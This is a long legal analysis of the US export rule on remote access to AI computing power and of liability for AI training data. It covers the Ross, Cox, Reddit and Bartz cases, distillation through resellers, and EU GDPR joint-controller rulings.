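Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

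Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. At 15,832 each, 757 H100s come to 11,984,824 and 758 come to 12,000,656, so the 758th chip crosses the threshold. The margin is small enough that a slightly lower figure of 15,824 per chip would move the crossing point to 759. BIS has not translated the threshold into hardware, but the National Law Review made these estimates:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
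|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. That allowance applied to chips shipped to a customer, whereas section 744.24 applies to the access a data centre gives to covered companies. A data centre with 20,000 H100s can rent 19,000 of them to German companies without approaching the threshold. If it rents 400 each to two unrelated Chinese companies, the total is about 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold on the most natural reading of the section, because it refers to covered "companies" in the plural.

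Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule adds up access across "linked data centers". These are sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, and a digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would add them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves covered companies from the rest. A developer might rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected firms and train a different model at each, in which case neither data centre would reach the threshold of 12 million. If the developer joined the two sites to train one model, BIS could argue that they had become linked.

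TPP also measures speed rather than the total amount of computing. A model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train it, depends on both how fast the chips are and how long they run. If a developer rents 750 H100s, just under the limit, and they achieve 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, they perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. With 1,500 chips, the developer would finish the same work in six months. The threshold therefore slows down a developer who stays under it, but does not cap the training compute of its model.

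### Models supplied to covered companies

Suppose a company in Dubai with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, trains a model and sends the weights to a developer in Shanghai. The developer never uses the chips itself. Whether the Malaysian data centre has provided computing power "for" the developer depends on how broadly that word is interpreted.

BIS says in the rule's preamble, as Holland & Knight quote it, that the requirement extends to access for an uncovered customer that trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (The rule says "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.) The requirement applies only if the supplier has reason to know about the arrangement.

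Training a model "for" a Chinese company suggests that the company ordered it. Providing a model to the company requires no order, so this part of the preamble is a receipt-of-output test, which depends on whether the company receives the model. As worded, it would apply even if the Dubai company had decided to build the model on its own initiative and found its Chinese customer afterwards, provided the chip supplier or data centre had reason to know of the sale when it made its own transfer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule similarly, as covering remote access used to train or supply models that go to such companies.

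The test has no obvious limit. If a French lab trains a model on rented chips in Norway and publishes the weights for anyone to download, Chinese companies will probably be among the users. On a literal reading, the lab is "providing" a model to them. But publishing weights for everyone is a weaker link than delivering them to a named customer, and BIS may not have meant to include it. The preamble also doesn't make clear how much of a model's training must count towards the threshold when only one of its many buyers is Chinese. A court would start with the words "to or for" in the regulation itself, and might more readily find that they cover a commissioned model than one sold off the shelf.

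The AI Diffusion Rule had directly controlled the weights of certain advanced models. A cloud provider could face liability for aiding a customer that exported such weights without a licence, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. The November rule deletes the control on weights. Supplying a model to a Chinese company now matters under section 744.24 because of what it implies about the chips, and any missing licence would be for the hardware.

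### Changes of use after delivery

A data centre may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive, then sign one a year later. The seller has done nothing wrong, because it could not have known. BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in the same racks. The data centre's owner or operator, "or other party making the transfer", must get a licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale.

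To make sure the data centre knows this, a supplier that ships without a licence must tell it that switching to the restricted use later will need authorisation. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, in the National Law Review (2026), adds that the supplier must tell the data centre to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. An operator that has received such a notice can hardly claim later that it did not know about the rule.

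Data centres that provided "significant" computing power to covered companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a data centre would be violating. The threat may be vague because a data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not changed the use of its chips, so it is difficult to say when a new transfer took place. BIS can still refuse to let it have more chips. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared have a separate 30-day period to arrive under the old rules.

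The duty to get a licence falls mainly on the party that supplies or operates the chips. The control exists because of the Chinese developer that rents them, but the developer ordinarily exports nothing. To act against the developer, BIS would have to show that it caused someone else's violation, or put it on the Entity List. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips, which may penalise a government that neither rented nor provided the computing power.

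### Knowledge and customer checks

Section 744.24 uses the EAR's general definition of knowledge, which, as Jones Day notes, includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true. The definition also allows this awareness to be inferred from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. This standard is easier to meet than the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech*, which also required deliberate steps to avoid confirming the fact. A chip seller that is aware of a high probability that its buyer serves Chinese developers therefore has knowledge under the EAR, even if it took no steps to avoid confirming it.

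A seller that has never thought about the question would be harder to hold liable under the definition alone. Under an explanatory note to section 744.24, sellers must therefore obtain, and be able to give BIS, enough information about the data centre's own "know your customer" checks. Those checks should establish whether people or companies in Macau or a Group D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. This means the chip seller has to find out about companies with which it has no contract.

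Under the note, a data centre's refusal or inability to answer is also "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", unless the seller resolves the problem before going ahead. Suppose a Malaysian operator tells an American server company that its customer list is confidential. If the server company ships anyway, BIS can presume that it knew of a prohibited use, even though it learned nothing about the customers. This moves the burden of clearing up the doubt from the regulator to the seller, who has to do it before the shipment rather than at a hearing years later.

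The checks cover more than the licence requirement seems to. A company counts as covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of the listed places, but the checks in the note also cover ownership or control by any person there, including an individual. According to the National Law Review, BIS explained that companies might otherwise escape the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Holland & Knight think the note may broaden the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Until BIS clarifies the point, a seller that discovers that a Chinese individual owns or controls a Singapore customer has a reason to investigate further, but cannot be certain that it needs a licence.

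Checking who rents the computing power also addresses a weakness of the ownership tests, which might have missed Megaspeed because no Chinese company appeared to own it. A seller dealing with a similar operator today would have to ask who uses the chips as well as who owns the operator. The rule gives suppliers their own duty, of a kind missing in *Taamneh*, so BIS need not show that a supplier joined in a customer's wrongdoing.

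### Exemptions and licences

The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as an online shop's list of suggested purchases. The systems must be designed and used only for that purpose, and a system that generates new content does not qualify. A Chinese video company could therefore rent a large cluster in Thailand to choose which clips its users see, but it would lose the exemption if it also used the chips to train a chatbot.

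The exemption also requires a report to BIS. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* links to the reporting instructions and warns that they may change. No other general exceptions apply unless BIS provides for them, but BIS will consider licence applications case by case rather than presume refusal. It can also extend the requirement by telling a company directly that it needs a licence for particular items, customers or destinations.

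### The agency's authority and the Remote Access Security Act

The new rule is hard to reconcile with BIS's old advice that providing computing power is not an export. WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, gives the agency power to regulate all of these services. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through cloud services. Critics can cite that support as a sign that BIS did not already have the power.

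Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. According to WilmerHale, it had not become law by November 18. If it is still not law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS replies that section 744.24 is "a logical extension of existing controls", because covered companies already needed a licence to receive the chips. The rule also regulates hardware, at least in form. An American company shipping 5,000 chips to Malaysia is plainly exporting goods, and BIS has long made exports depend on what the recipient will do with them. The agency's support for the bill does not prove that it lacked this power, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

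The argument is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully and now accepts a Chinese customer, because the chips stay where they are and the operator keeps possession of them. BIS has to rely on the idea that an in-country transfer includes a change in "end use or end user". The rule has a basis in ordinary export law if renting time on a chip makes the renter its end user, but if the operator remains the user and only sells a service, the old advice fits the transaction better. The 90-day demand is the part of the rule most open to challenge, since it applies to data centres that may have changed nothing.

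### The dispute over the 2023 rule

BIS also says that many rentals already needed a licence before November 2026, because it broadly reads the words "for an entity" in the 2023 headquarters test. According to the preamble, these words have always included chips for a data centre where a covered company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user".

This older control, as BIS now reads it, has no minimum size. If a Shanghai developer rents 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre, it uses 75% of the computing power, so the 2023 control applies even though the rented chips total only about 4.7 million TPP. If it rents 1,000 of 20,000 chips in a large data centre, its share is 5%, but the rented chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so section 744.24 applies instead.

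The National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. Companies built data centres for Chinese customers believing this was lawful, and BIS now says it never was. Morrison Foerster likewise calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. Lawyers' early descriptions of the rule give these objections some support. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explained the worldwide requirement as a way to stop companies getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches, which is a different problem from renting.

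BIS argues in its defence that the word "for" was always in the text. When a data centre buys its chips to serve a single Chinese customer, it makes sense to say the chips are for that customer. The 50% line is harder to defend, because nothing in the phrase "for an entity" suggests it. The agency's account also fits poorly with the policy statement of May 2025, which addressed chips that cloud providers would use to train models for Chinese companies and tied the licence requirement to knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use. If the 2023 control already required a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main user, the military condition would have been unnecessary in many of those cases. BIS can answer that it was describing other controls in the statement and did not promise that they were the only ones.

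BIS therefore has a stronger case for applying its reading to future shipments than for punishing past ones. American courts are reluctant to let an agency penalise conduct when its published rules did not give fair warning, and a company could point to BIS's own advice on cloud computing. That defence would be less convincing from a data centre that had concealed who its customer was.

### What a data centre can find out

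A data centre operator knows who signed the contract and who pays the bills, but it also may not know whom that customer serves. The customer could be a reseller whose client is training a model for somebody else. Each additional intermediary makes this information harder to get and easier to falsify.

The size of the threshold partly resolves this, because a customer that wants 758 H100s is renting 95 servers of eight chips each. An operator can reasonably ask such a customer for its ownership records, the purpose of the work and the names of its own large clients before signing. BIS had already expected similar checks elsewhere. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews certain chip exports in January 2026. Conditions in the Federal Register for exports to China require the recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC)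 procedures" to prevent remote use by unauthorised parties.

The answer works less well when many small customers together exceed the threshold, because the operator then has to check accounts that would not attract attention individually. Confidentiality can be an obstacle even when the customers are large. An operator that has promised not to name its clients, or is forbidden to by local law, is "unable to provide" the information, so the presumption against the seller applies just as it would if the operator were hiding something. Honest operators may have to renegotiate their contracts before they can buy more chips.

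An operator that checks who owns a customer also learns little about where the model's weights will go. The Dubai company in the earlier example can truthfully say that it has no Chinese owners, train its model, and send the weights to Shanghai after the rental ends. The operator can forbid this in the contract but cannot see the files once they leave its machines. If the operator asked sensible questions and had no warning signs, BIS would struggle to show that the operator had knowledge. BIS would have to pursue the Dubai company instead, perhaps as the "other party making the transfer", and prove that the company already intended to supply the model when it used the chips.

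## Copying done by a hired firm

An AI company that hires another firm to collect training data usually copies the data itself when it stores the delivered files on its servers and its engineers prepare them for training. Under US copyright law, each of those copies can be an infringement, so the company may be liable for its own copying whether or not a court attributes the contractor's copying to it. By contrast, a developer that rents chips abroad ordinarily exports nothing itself.

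Copying is a restricted act when the copyright owner has not permitted it and no exception applies. The main American exception is fair use, which courts decide case by case. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) contrasts fair use with the European Union's written exceptions for text and data mining, one of which is for research organisations.

### Ross Intelligence and the LegalEase memos

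Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that American lawyers use to search court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, which briefly summarise the points of law in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from the decisions. It needed legal questions and answers to train the system, so it asked for a licence to use Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

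Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, a legal-research company. It paid LegalEase more than a million dollars for about 25,000 "Bulk Memos", according to the first main ruling in the case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2023). Each memo had one question and four to six quotations from court decisions, rated by how well they answered it. LegalEase produced the memos by hand and, for a time, with a bot that scraped text. It also used a subcontractor, Morae Global. Neither side distinguished between the two firms' conduct, so the court did not have to decide how responsibility passes along a longer chain of contractors.

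Bibas (2025) reports in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that LegalEase gave the lawyers who wrote the memos a guide to creating questions from Westlaw headnotes. LegalEase told them in the guide not to simply copy and paste. Thomson Reuters said the resulting questions were essentially headnotes with question marks at the end. Ross admitted that the headnotes had influenced the questions but said lawyers had drafted the questions. The real examples are sealed, so Bibas made one up. In it, a headnote states that originality means independent creation with a minimal degree of creativity, and the memo asks, in almost the same words, whether originality means that.

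Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023. While preparing for the trial, he studied the material more closely and decided he had been wrong. In February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on much of its claim. He compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the matching memo questions and court decisions, and held that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them, counting only those whose wording closely tracked the memo question but not the decision. A jury still has to determine whether some of the copyrights had expired.

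The ruling did not depend on treating LegalEase as Ross's agent, because Ross had copied the memos itself. Thomson Reuters had said that Ross stored them on a server, copied them into its machine-learning system, sent another copy to a second server, put more on employees' computers, and copied parts into a further document for labelling. Ross did not contest this, and its lawyer later confirmed that it had used 80% of the memos for initial training and 20% to check the results. LegalEase's conduct still mattered, because Ross's copies could infringe only if the memos themselves reproduced protected text.

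Ross also argued that any infringement was innocent. Bibas replied that innocence can reduce damages but not remove liability, and that Ross could not get even that reduction because the headnotes carried a copyright notice. A data buyer in Ross's position is therefore liable even if its contractor deceived it about where the text came from.

Thomson Reuters had to prove the copying, which is often difficult for an outsider. Kochetkov notes that developers and data intermediaries hold the evidence of which works were used in training, while authors generally cannot find out. Thomson Reuters had unusually good evidence because it came from Ross's own expert. She had paired each memo question with the most similar headnote and rated the match on a scale of one to five, and the list of 2,830 came from her ratings.

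Ross had to prove fair use, which would have meant that no one had infringed. It pointed out that its users saw only court decisions, never headnotes, and that courts had allowed developers to copy software as an intermediate step towards a new product. Bibas answered that those developers had needed to copy code to reach the unprotected ideas or functions inside it. Ross did not need to copy, because it could have written its own training material or hired LegalEase to write it without infringing.

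The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the decision in September 2026. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* dates the ruling to September 29, while Scott (2026), in *3rd Circ. Westlaw AI Ruling Offers Tactics For Fair Use Fights*, gives September 30 and adds that the court first filed its opinion under seal. Bibas had found that the amount of text taken favoured Ross, because users never saw that text. The appeals judges found that it weighed against Ross, because Ross had copied whole headnotes when the court decisions were freely available. They wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

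The appeal covered only whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair, so it did not settle whether Ross was responsible for LegalEase's own copying. It also concerned a tool that finds existing text, and Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* stresses that the court left open whether training a generative model on protected works can be fair. The case now returns to the trial court for the remaining issues and damages. Ross no longer operates, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), so Thomson Reuters may have little to collect.

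### Direct, contributory and vicarious liability

A copyright owner can pursue a data buyer by three routes. Thomson Reuters tried all of them against Ross:

| Route | What the owner must prove about the buyer | Is knowledge required? | Result so far in *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | It copied protected text itself | No | Thomson Reuters won on 2,243 headnotes |
| Contributory, under the 2023 test | It knew of the contractor's infringement and induced or materially contributed to it | Yes | Left for trial |
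| Vicarious | It had the right and ability to control the infringement, and a direct financial interest in it | No | Left for trial |

Thomson Reuters had strong evidence that Ross knew LegalEase was using Westlaw. Bibas held that this was not enough for contributory liability, because a legal-research firm can use Westlaw without infringing copyright. Thomson Reuters then argued that LegalEase had broken the terms of its Westlaw licence, that everything it did on Westlaw was therefore infringement, and that Ross knew about the breach. Bibas rejected this too, because breaking a licence infringes copyright only if the act also violates one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. Similarly, an AI lab that knows its contractor is ignoring a website's terms does not necessarily know that the contractor is infringing copyright.

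On vicarious liability, Ross did not dispute its financial interest, since it had used the memos to train its main product. The parties disagreed about control: Thomson Reuters had testimony that Ross dictated LegalEase's practices, while Ross had evidence that LegalEase was secretive and resisted micromanagement. The test is whether the buyer had the "practical ability" to police the copying, regardless of how the contract describes the firm it hired.

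Control matters in much the same way under the independent contractor rule, so a buyer has a reason not to supervise its contractor closely. A lab that inspects its contractor's sources every week has more practical ability to stop infringement than one that waits for the files. But avoiding supervision would not have protected Ross from direct liability, because Ross made its own copies when the memos arrived. Checking the sources is therefore usually safer for a buyer of datasets.

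The direct route is less certain if the contractor delivers a finished model. Suppose LegalEase had trained the search tool itself and sent Ross only the weights. Ross would never have stored the memos, and Thomson Reuters would have had to show that the weights contained copies of its headnotes, or rely on contributory or vicarious liability. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that weights can count as copies because they are stable files from which someone may be able to extract the original text. The argument is persuasive for passages that a model has memorised and can reproduce, but much weaker for the rest of the training data, which may be impossible to recover.

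### *Cox v. Sony*

The 2023 test for contributory liability is now out of date. The US Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) began when Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, over music that its customers shared illegally. Over about two years, a monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to infringe. Sony pointed out that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

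The Supreme Court held that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Thomas, who also wrote the opinion in *Taamneh*, wrote that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can show this intent by proving either that the provider induced infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that customers infringe and failing to stop them is not enough.

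The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the decision as clarifying the legal standard. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) goes further and says it upends decades of lower-court rulings that based liability on knowledge. The decision does change the standard for a case like *Ross*. Under the 2023 test, Thomson Reuters could have won by proving that Ross knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it, for example by paying for it, but proving knowledge and payment is probably no longer enough.

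This is not certain, because Thomas wrote about providers of services, and Ross was a customer. But the majority said it was "loath to expand" liability for other people's infringement beyond its earlier decisions, so a court is likely to require proof of inducement for buyers too. Inducement is easier to prove against a buyer than against an internet provider, because the buyer specifies what it wants. A lab that sends a contractor a list of 10,000 novels it has no right to copy and orders the full text of each has induced the copying. It has not induced copying if it orders 10,000 original stories and the contractor secretly takes them from published books.

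Ross falls between these examples. In 2025 Bibas remarked that Ross had gone ahead after being refused a licence, "arguably inducing LegalEase's copying", but he was discussing bad faith and did not decide whether Ross had induced the copying. The refusal alone is weak evidence of inducement, since Ross could lawfully have commissioned memos written directly from court decisions. Proof that Ross had written or approved the guide to using headnotes would be much stronger evidence. Ross said that it had never specifically told LegalEase to use Westlaw.

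Wilful blindness, which stood in for knowledge in *Global-Tech*, also carries less weight after *Cox*, because the owner must now show encouragement as well.

*Cox* gives suppliers of tools broad protection. General scraping software, file storage and rented computing power all have many lawful uses, so a cloud provider would not be contributorily liable just because a publisher had warned it that a named customer was training on pirated books. It could be liable if it advertised its service as a way to copy books without paying. The export rule on remote access is stricter on suppliers that ignore warning signs. *Cox* also does not protect a supplier from liability for copies it makes itself, so a contractor like LegalEase, which sells text it has copied, could still face a claim for direct infringement.

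Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting contributory liability to two forms. She would have kept a third, ordinary aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent when a helper knows that its act is substantially certain to assist a particular wrong. Cox did not know enough to meet that test, because the notices identified a connection, which might serve a household or a whole university, without showing who had infringed. A cloud provider whose engineers support one company's training run would have less doubt about who the user was. It might be liable under Sotomayor's approach, but the majority's rule would protect it unless it had encouraged the infringement or built a service for it.

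The Supreme Court declined to review the vicarious liability claim, which the appeals court had rejected because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. Copyright owners may now rely more on such claims against data buyers, which use the copied material in their own products and so have the financial interest that Cox lacked.

### Buying scraped search results

In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued three scraping services, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in a federal court in New York. It also sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Reddit sells licences for its content to AI companies, including Google and OpenAI. It alleged that the scraping services had taken Reddit text from Google's search results by getting past Google's controls on automated access, and that Perplexity was a customer of at least one of them.

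Reddit could not easily copy Thomson Reuters' strategy, because its users generally keep the copyright in what they post. It relied mainly on section 1201 of the copyright title of the United States Code, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also claimed unfair competition and unjust enrichment. Reddit alleges that the scraping services bypassed the controls and sold the results, and that Perplexity bought material it knew it could not get from Reddit directly. Reddit says that in 2024 it told Perplexity to stop scraping the site, and that references to Reddit in Perplexity's answers then increased about fortyfold.

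Reddit also says it set a trap by publishing a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. If so, the test is good evidence that Perplexity received text taken from Google's results. It does not show who got past the controls, or whether Perplexity had asked for that or knew how its supplier worked.

Perplexity has said publicly that it summarises and cites Reddit discussions and does not train AI models on them. That may help rebut the suggestion that it built a model from Reddit's data, but liability under section 1201 does not depend on training. A better defence is that the controls belonged to Google, not Reddit, and regulated access to search pages that anyone could open in a browser. The scraping services can make the same argument. Reddit can answer that the law allows any person injured by a violation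 to sue, and that a control can protect copyrighted posts even if another company operates it.

The buyer has a further defence that the scrapers lack. Section 1201 prohibits bypassing access controls, and also prohibits selling technology or services designed mainly for that purpose. It does not expressly mention someone who only buys the text afterwards. After *Cisco* and *Cox*, a court may be unwilling to extend the statute to such a buyer. Reddit's position would be stronger if it could prove that Perplexity had ordered the bypassing, because Perplexity would then be more than a recipient.

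### Buying a lawful copy later

A company that discovers infringing material in a dataset may try to remedy the infringement by buying the works or a licence. *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) dealt with a similar attempt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded millions of pirated books for a permanent library, and later bought and scanned many print books. Legal 500 reports that Judge Alsup found that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but building a central library from pirated copies was not.

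Alsup also said that buying a book later would not free Anthropic from liability for having pirated it earlier, though the purchase might affect the damages. The parties settled, so this remains the view of a single trial judge. It fits the ordinary rule that infringement happens when someone makes the copy. Utsunomiya and colleagues compare the infringer to a thief who returns stolen property, who may get a lighter punishment but has still committed theft. They apply the same reasoning to deleting the data or filtering the model's output after training. But they assume that any unauthorised training on protected works infringes copyright, which goes further than *Bartz*, where the court allowed training on purchased books without their authors' agreement.

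Anthropic had downloaded the books itself, so Judge Alsup did not have to decide whether it was responsible for a contractor's act. But the rule that later purchases do not excuse earlier copying also affects a lab that hires a contractor. If a contractor delivers 50,000 pirated books and the lab loads them in March, buying the books in June does not make the March copies lawful. A licence could resolve the matter only if the copyright owners also agreed to give up their past claims. A law on restricted training could instead let a regulator approve a training run retroactively, but a lab could not assume this unless the law said so.

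### Training on answers bought from resellers

A lab can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Companies often do this with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it with Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China, and said that labs there got access through services that resell access to American models. These claims come from a competitor's own investigation, and a court would need to see the evidence before accepting that a particular lab was behind particular accounts.

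Copyright, the basis of the claim against Ross, is of little help to a developer whose model's answers are copied. American law requires a human author, so most of those answers are probably unprotected. A lab that stores a million of them may have copied nothing that anyone owns, in which case receiving them would not be enough to make it liable. The developer's claim has to rest mainly on the promises a customer makes when it opens an account.

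A claim against the reseller is easier to make than one against the lab. If the reseller opened the accounts and the terms forbade resale, it broke its contract with Anthropic, whatever its customers did with the answers. The lab may have no contract with Anthropic, though it may be bound by the same terms if its own staff opened accounts or the reseller was acting as its agent. Otherwise Anthropic would have to argue that the lab wrongfully induced the reseller to break its contract, which generally requires showing that the lab knew about the contract and deliberately tried to bring about the breach.

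Thomson Reuters made this kind of claim against Ross, alleging that Ross had induced LegalEase to break its Westlaw contract by using the service to build a competing product, scraping it with a bot and sharing passwords. Bibas held in 2023 that federal copyright law displaced the claim about the competing product but not the claims about the bot and the passwords. By analogy, Anthropic would have a stronger claim over false accounts than over the training of a rival model. It is less clear whether copyright law would also displace a contract claim over text with no human author.

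The lab's role also matters. If its engineers write the questions and send them through a reseller, the lab directs the work and the reseller only passes messages, much as a data centre runs a customer's code. The engineers can see which model they are using and would struggle to deny knowing the restrictions its maker has published. A lab that buys a ready-made collection of questions and answers from a broker, however, may not know which model wrote them. Anthropic can examine the accounts and the questions, but the reseller and the lab hold the agreement that would show who ordered the work.

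## European tests of influence and preferential access: a commissioned app and a non-profit dataset

Ross was liable under US copyright law because it made its own copies of the files it had paid for. European data protection law can make a principal responsible before its contractor delivers anything. Under a different test in EU copyright law, a research body can lose its special permission to copy because of its ties to a company. The leading cases on the two tests concern a Covid app and a dataset for training image generators.

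### The app that Lithuania never bought

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of information about identifiable people, which includes collecting, storing, using and deleting it. A controller is the party that "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, alone or jointly with others. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A lab that hires a firm to record people's voices for a speech model would usually be the controller, and the firm its processor.

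The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has considered how little a principal can do and still be a controller. The dispute in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023), case C-683/21, began in March 2020, when Lithuania's health minister told the head of the National Public Health Centre to acquire an IT system for tracking people exposed to Covid-19. Three days later, someone claiming to represent the centre emailed the company IT sprendimai sėkmei (ITSS) to say that the centre had chosen it to build a mobile app. The centre's director received copies of the emails that followed, and other employees wrote to ITSS about the app's questions for users. The app's privacy policy named both the centre and ITSS as controllers.

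The app appeared in Google's store on April 4 and in Apple's two days later, and it ran until May 26. In that time 3,802 people used it, giving details such as their names, addresses, personal identification numbers and geographical coordinates. It also included questions about their health and whether they were obeying the isolation rules. The centre never signed a contract for the app. In mid-May it asked ITSS to remove its name, and in June it ended the purchase for lack of money.

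In February 2021 Lithuania's data protection inspectorate fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre argued that ITSS was the only controller, while ITSS argued that it was only a processor following the centre's instructions. The centre challenged its fine in a Vilnius court, which referred several questions to the CJEU.

### Influence over the processing

The CJEU held that a party can be a controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so takes part in deciding why and how it happens. The party need not give written instructions or be designated as a controller. On the facts before the court, the centre met this test in principle because it had commissioned the app to help manage the pandemic, expected the app to process users' data, and played an active part in choosing the questions.

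It made no difference that the centre had not processed any data itself, had no contract with ITSS, had never acquired the app and had not authorised its release. The privacy policy's mention of the centre would count only if the centre had expressly or implicitly agreed to it.

The centre could still escape responsibility for the data collected after the release if it had expressly objected before the app became available. The CJEU left the Vilnius court to establish whether it had. The request to remove the centre's name would not be enough, because it came almost six weeks after the app appeared in Google's store. A principal that only withholds its approval can also still be held responsible, because the CJEU required an express objection.

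Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads the judgment as a ruling on responsibility for AI tools, although she points out that it never mentions AI. The reading is reasonable, because the test depends on who made the decisions and not on the technology. Suppose a lab asks a firm to collect 10,000 recorded medical consultations for a diagnostic model, and specifies which diseases and patient details it wants. If the lab runs out of money and never takes delivery, it is probably still a controller for the collection. Its position is less certain if it orders "a model that can diagnose skin diseases" and leaves the choice of data to the firm. The lab has then set the purpose, but it has had much less influence over the means than the Lithuanian centre, whose employees helped write the questions. (The EU's AI Act separately defines who is the provider of a model.)

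The CJEU also held that using real personal data to test an IT system counts as processing, because the reason for an operation does not affect whether it is processing. The tests in this case used invented data, except for the telephone numbers of employees at another Lithuanian company, which ran the national system for monitoring infectious diseases and had to receive copies of the app's data. Invented data and properly anonymised data fall outside the rule. A contractor that tests a model on real patient records is therefore processing personal data even if nobody releases the model.

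### Joint control

Two parties are joint controllers if they determine the purposes and means of the processing together. According to the CJEU, each must meet the definition of a controller in its own right. They may make one decision together or separate decisions that complement each other, provided that each decision has a tangible effect on why and how the processing happens. They need no agreement between them. The GDPR requires joint controllers to make an arrangement dividing their duties, but they cannot avoid joint control by failing to make one.

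In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a page on Facebook, which placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience. The CJEU held that the company was jointly responsible with Facebook because it had helped shape the data processing by choosing criteria for the statistics. The company could be responsible without having access to any individual visitor's data. The judges added that joint responsibility need not be equal. The parties may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so a court has to assess each one's responsibility on the facts.

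A company can be responsible for only one stage of data processing, as in *Fashion ID* (2019). An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked on it. Embedding the button made the shop a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because the shop had no say in that. Similarly, if two labs jointly commission a set of voice recordings and one later uses it to train a voice-cloning model, both may be responsible for the recordings but only one for the training.

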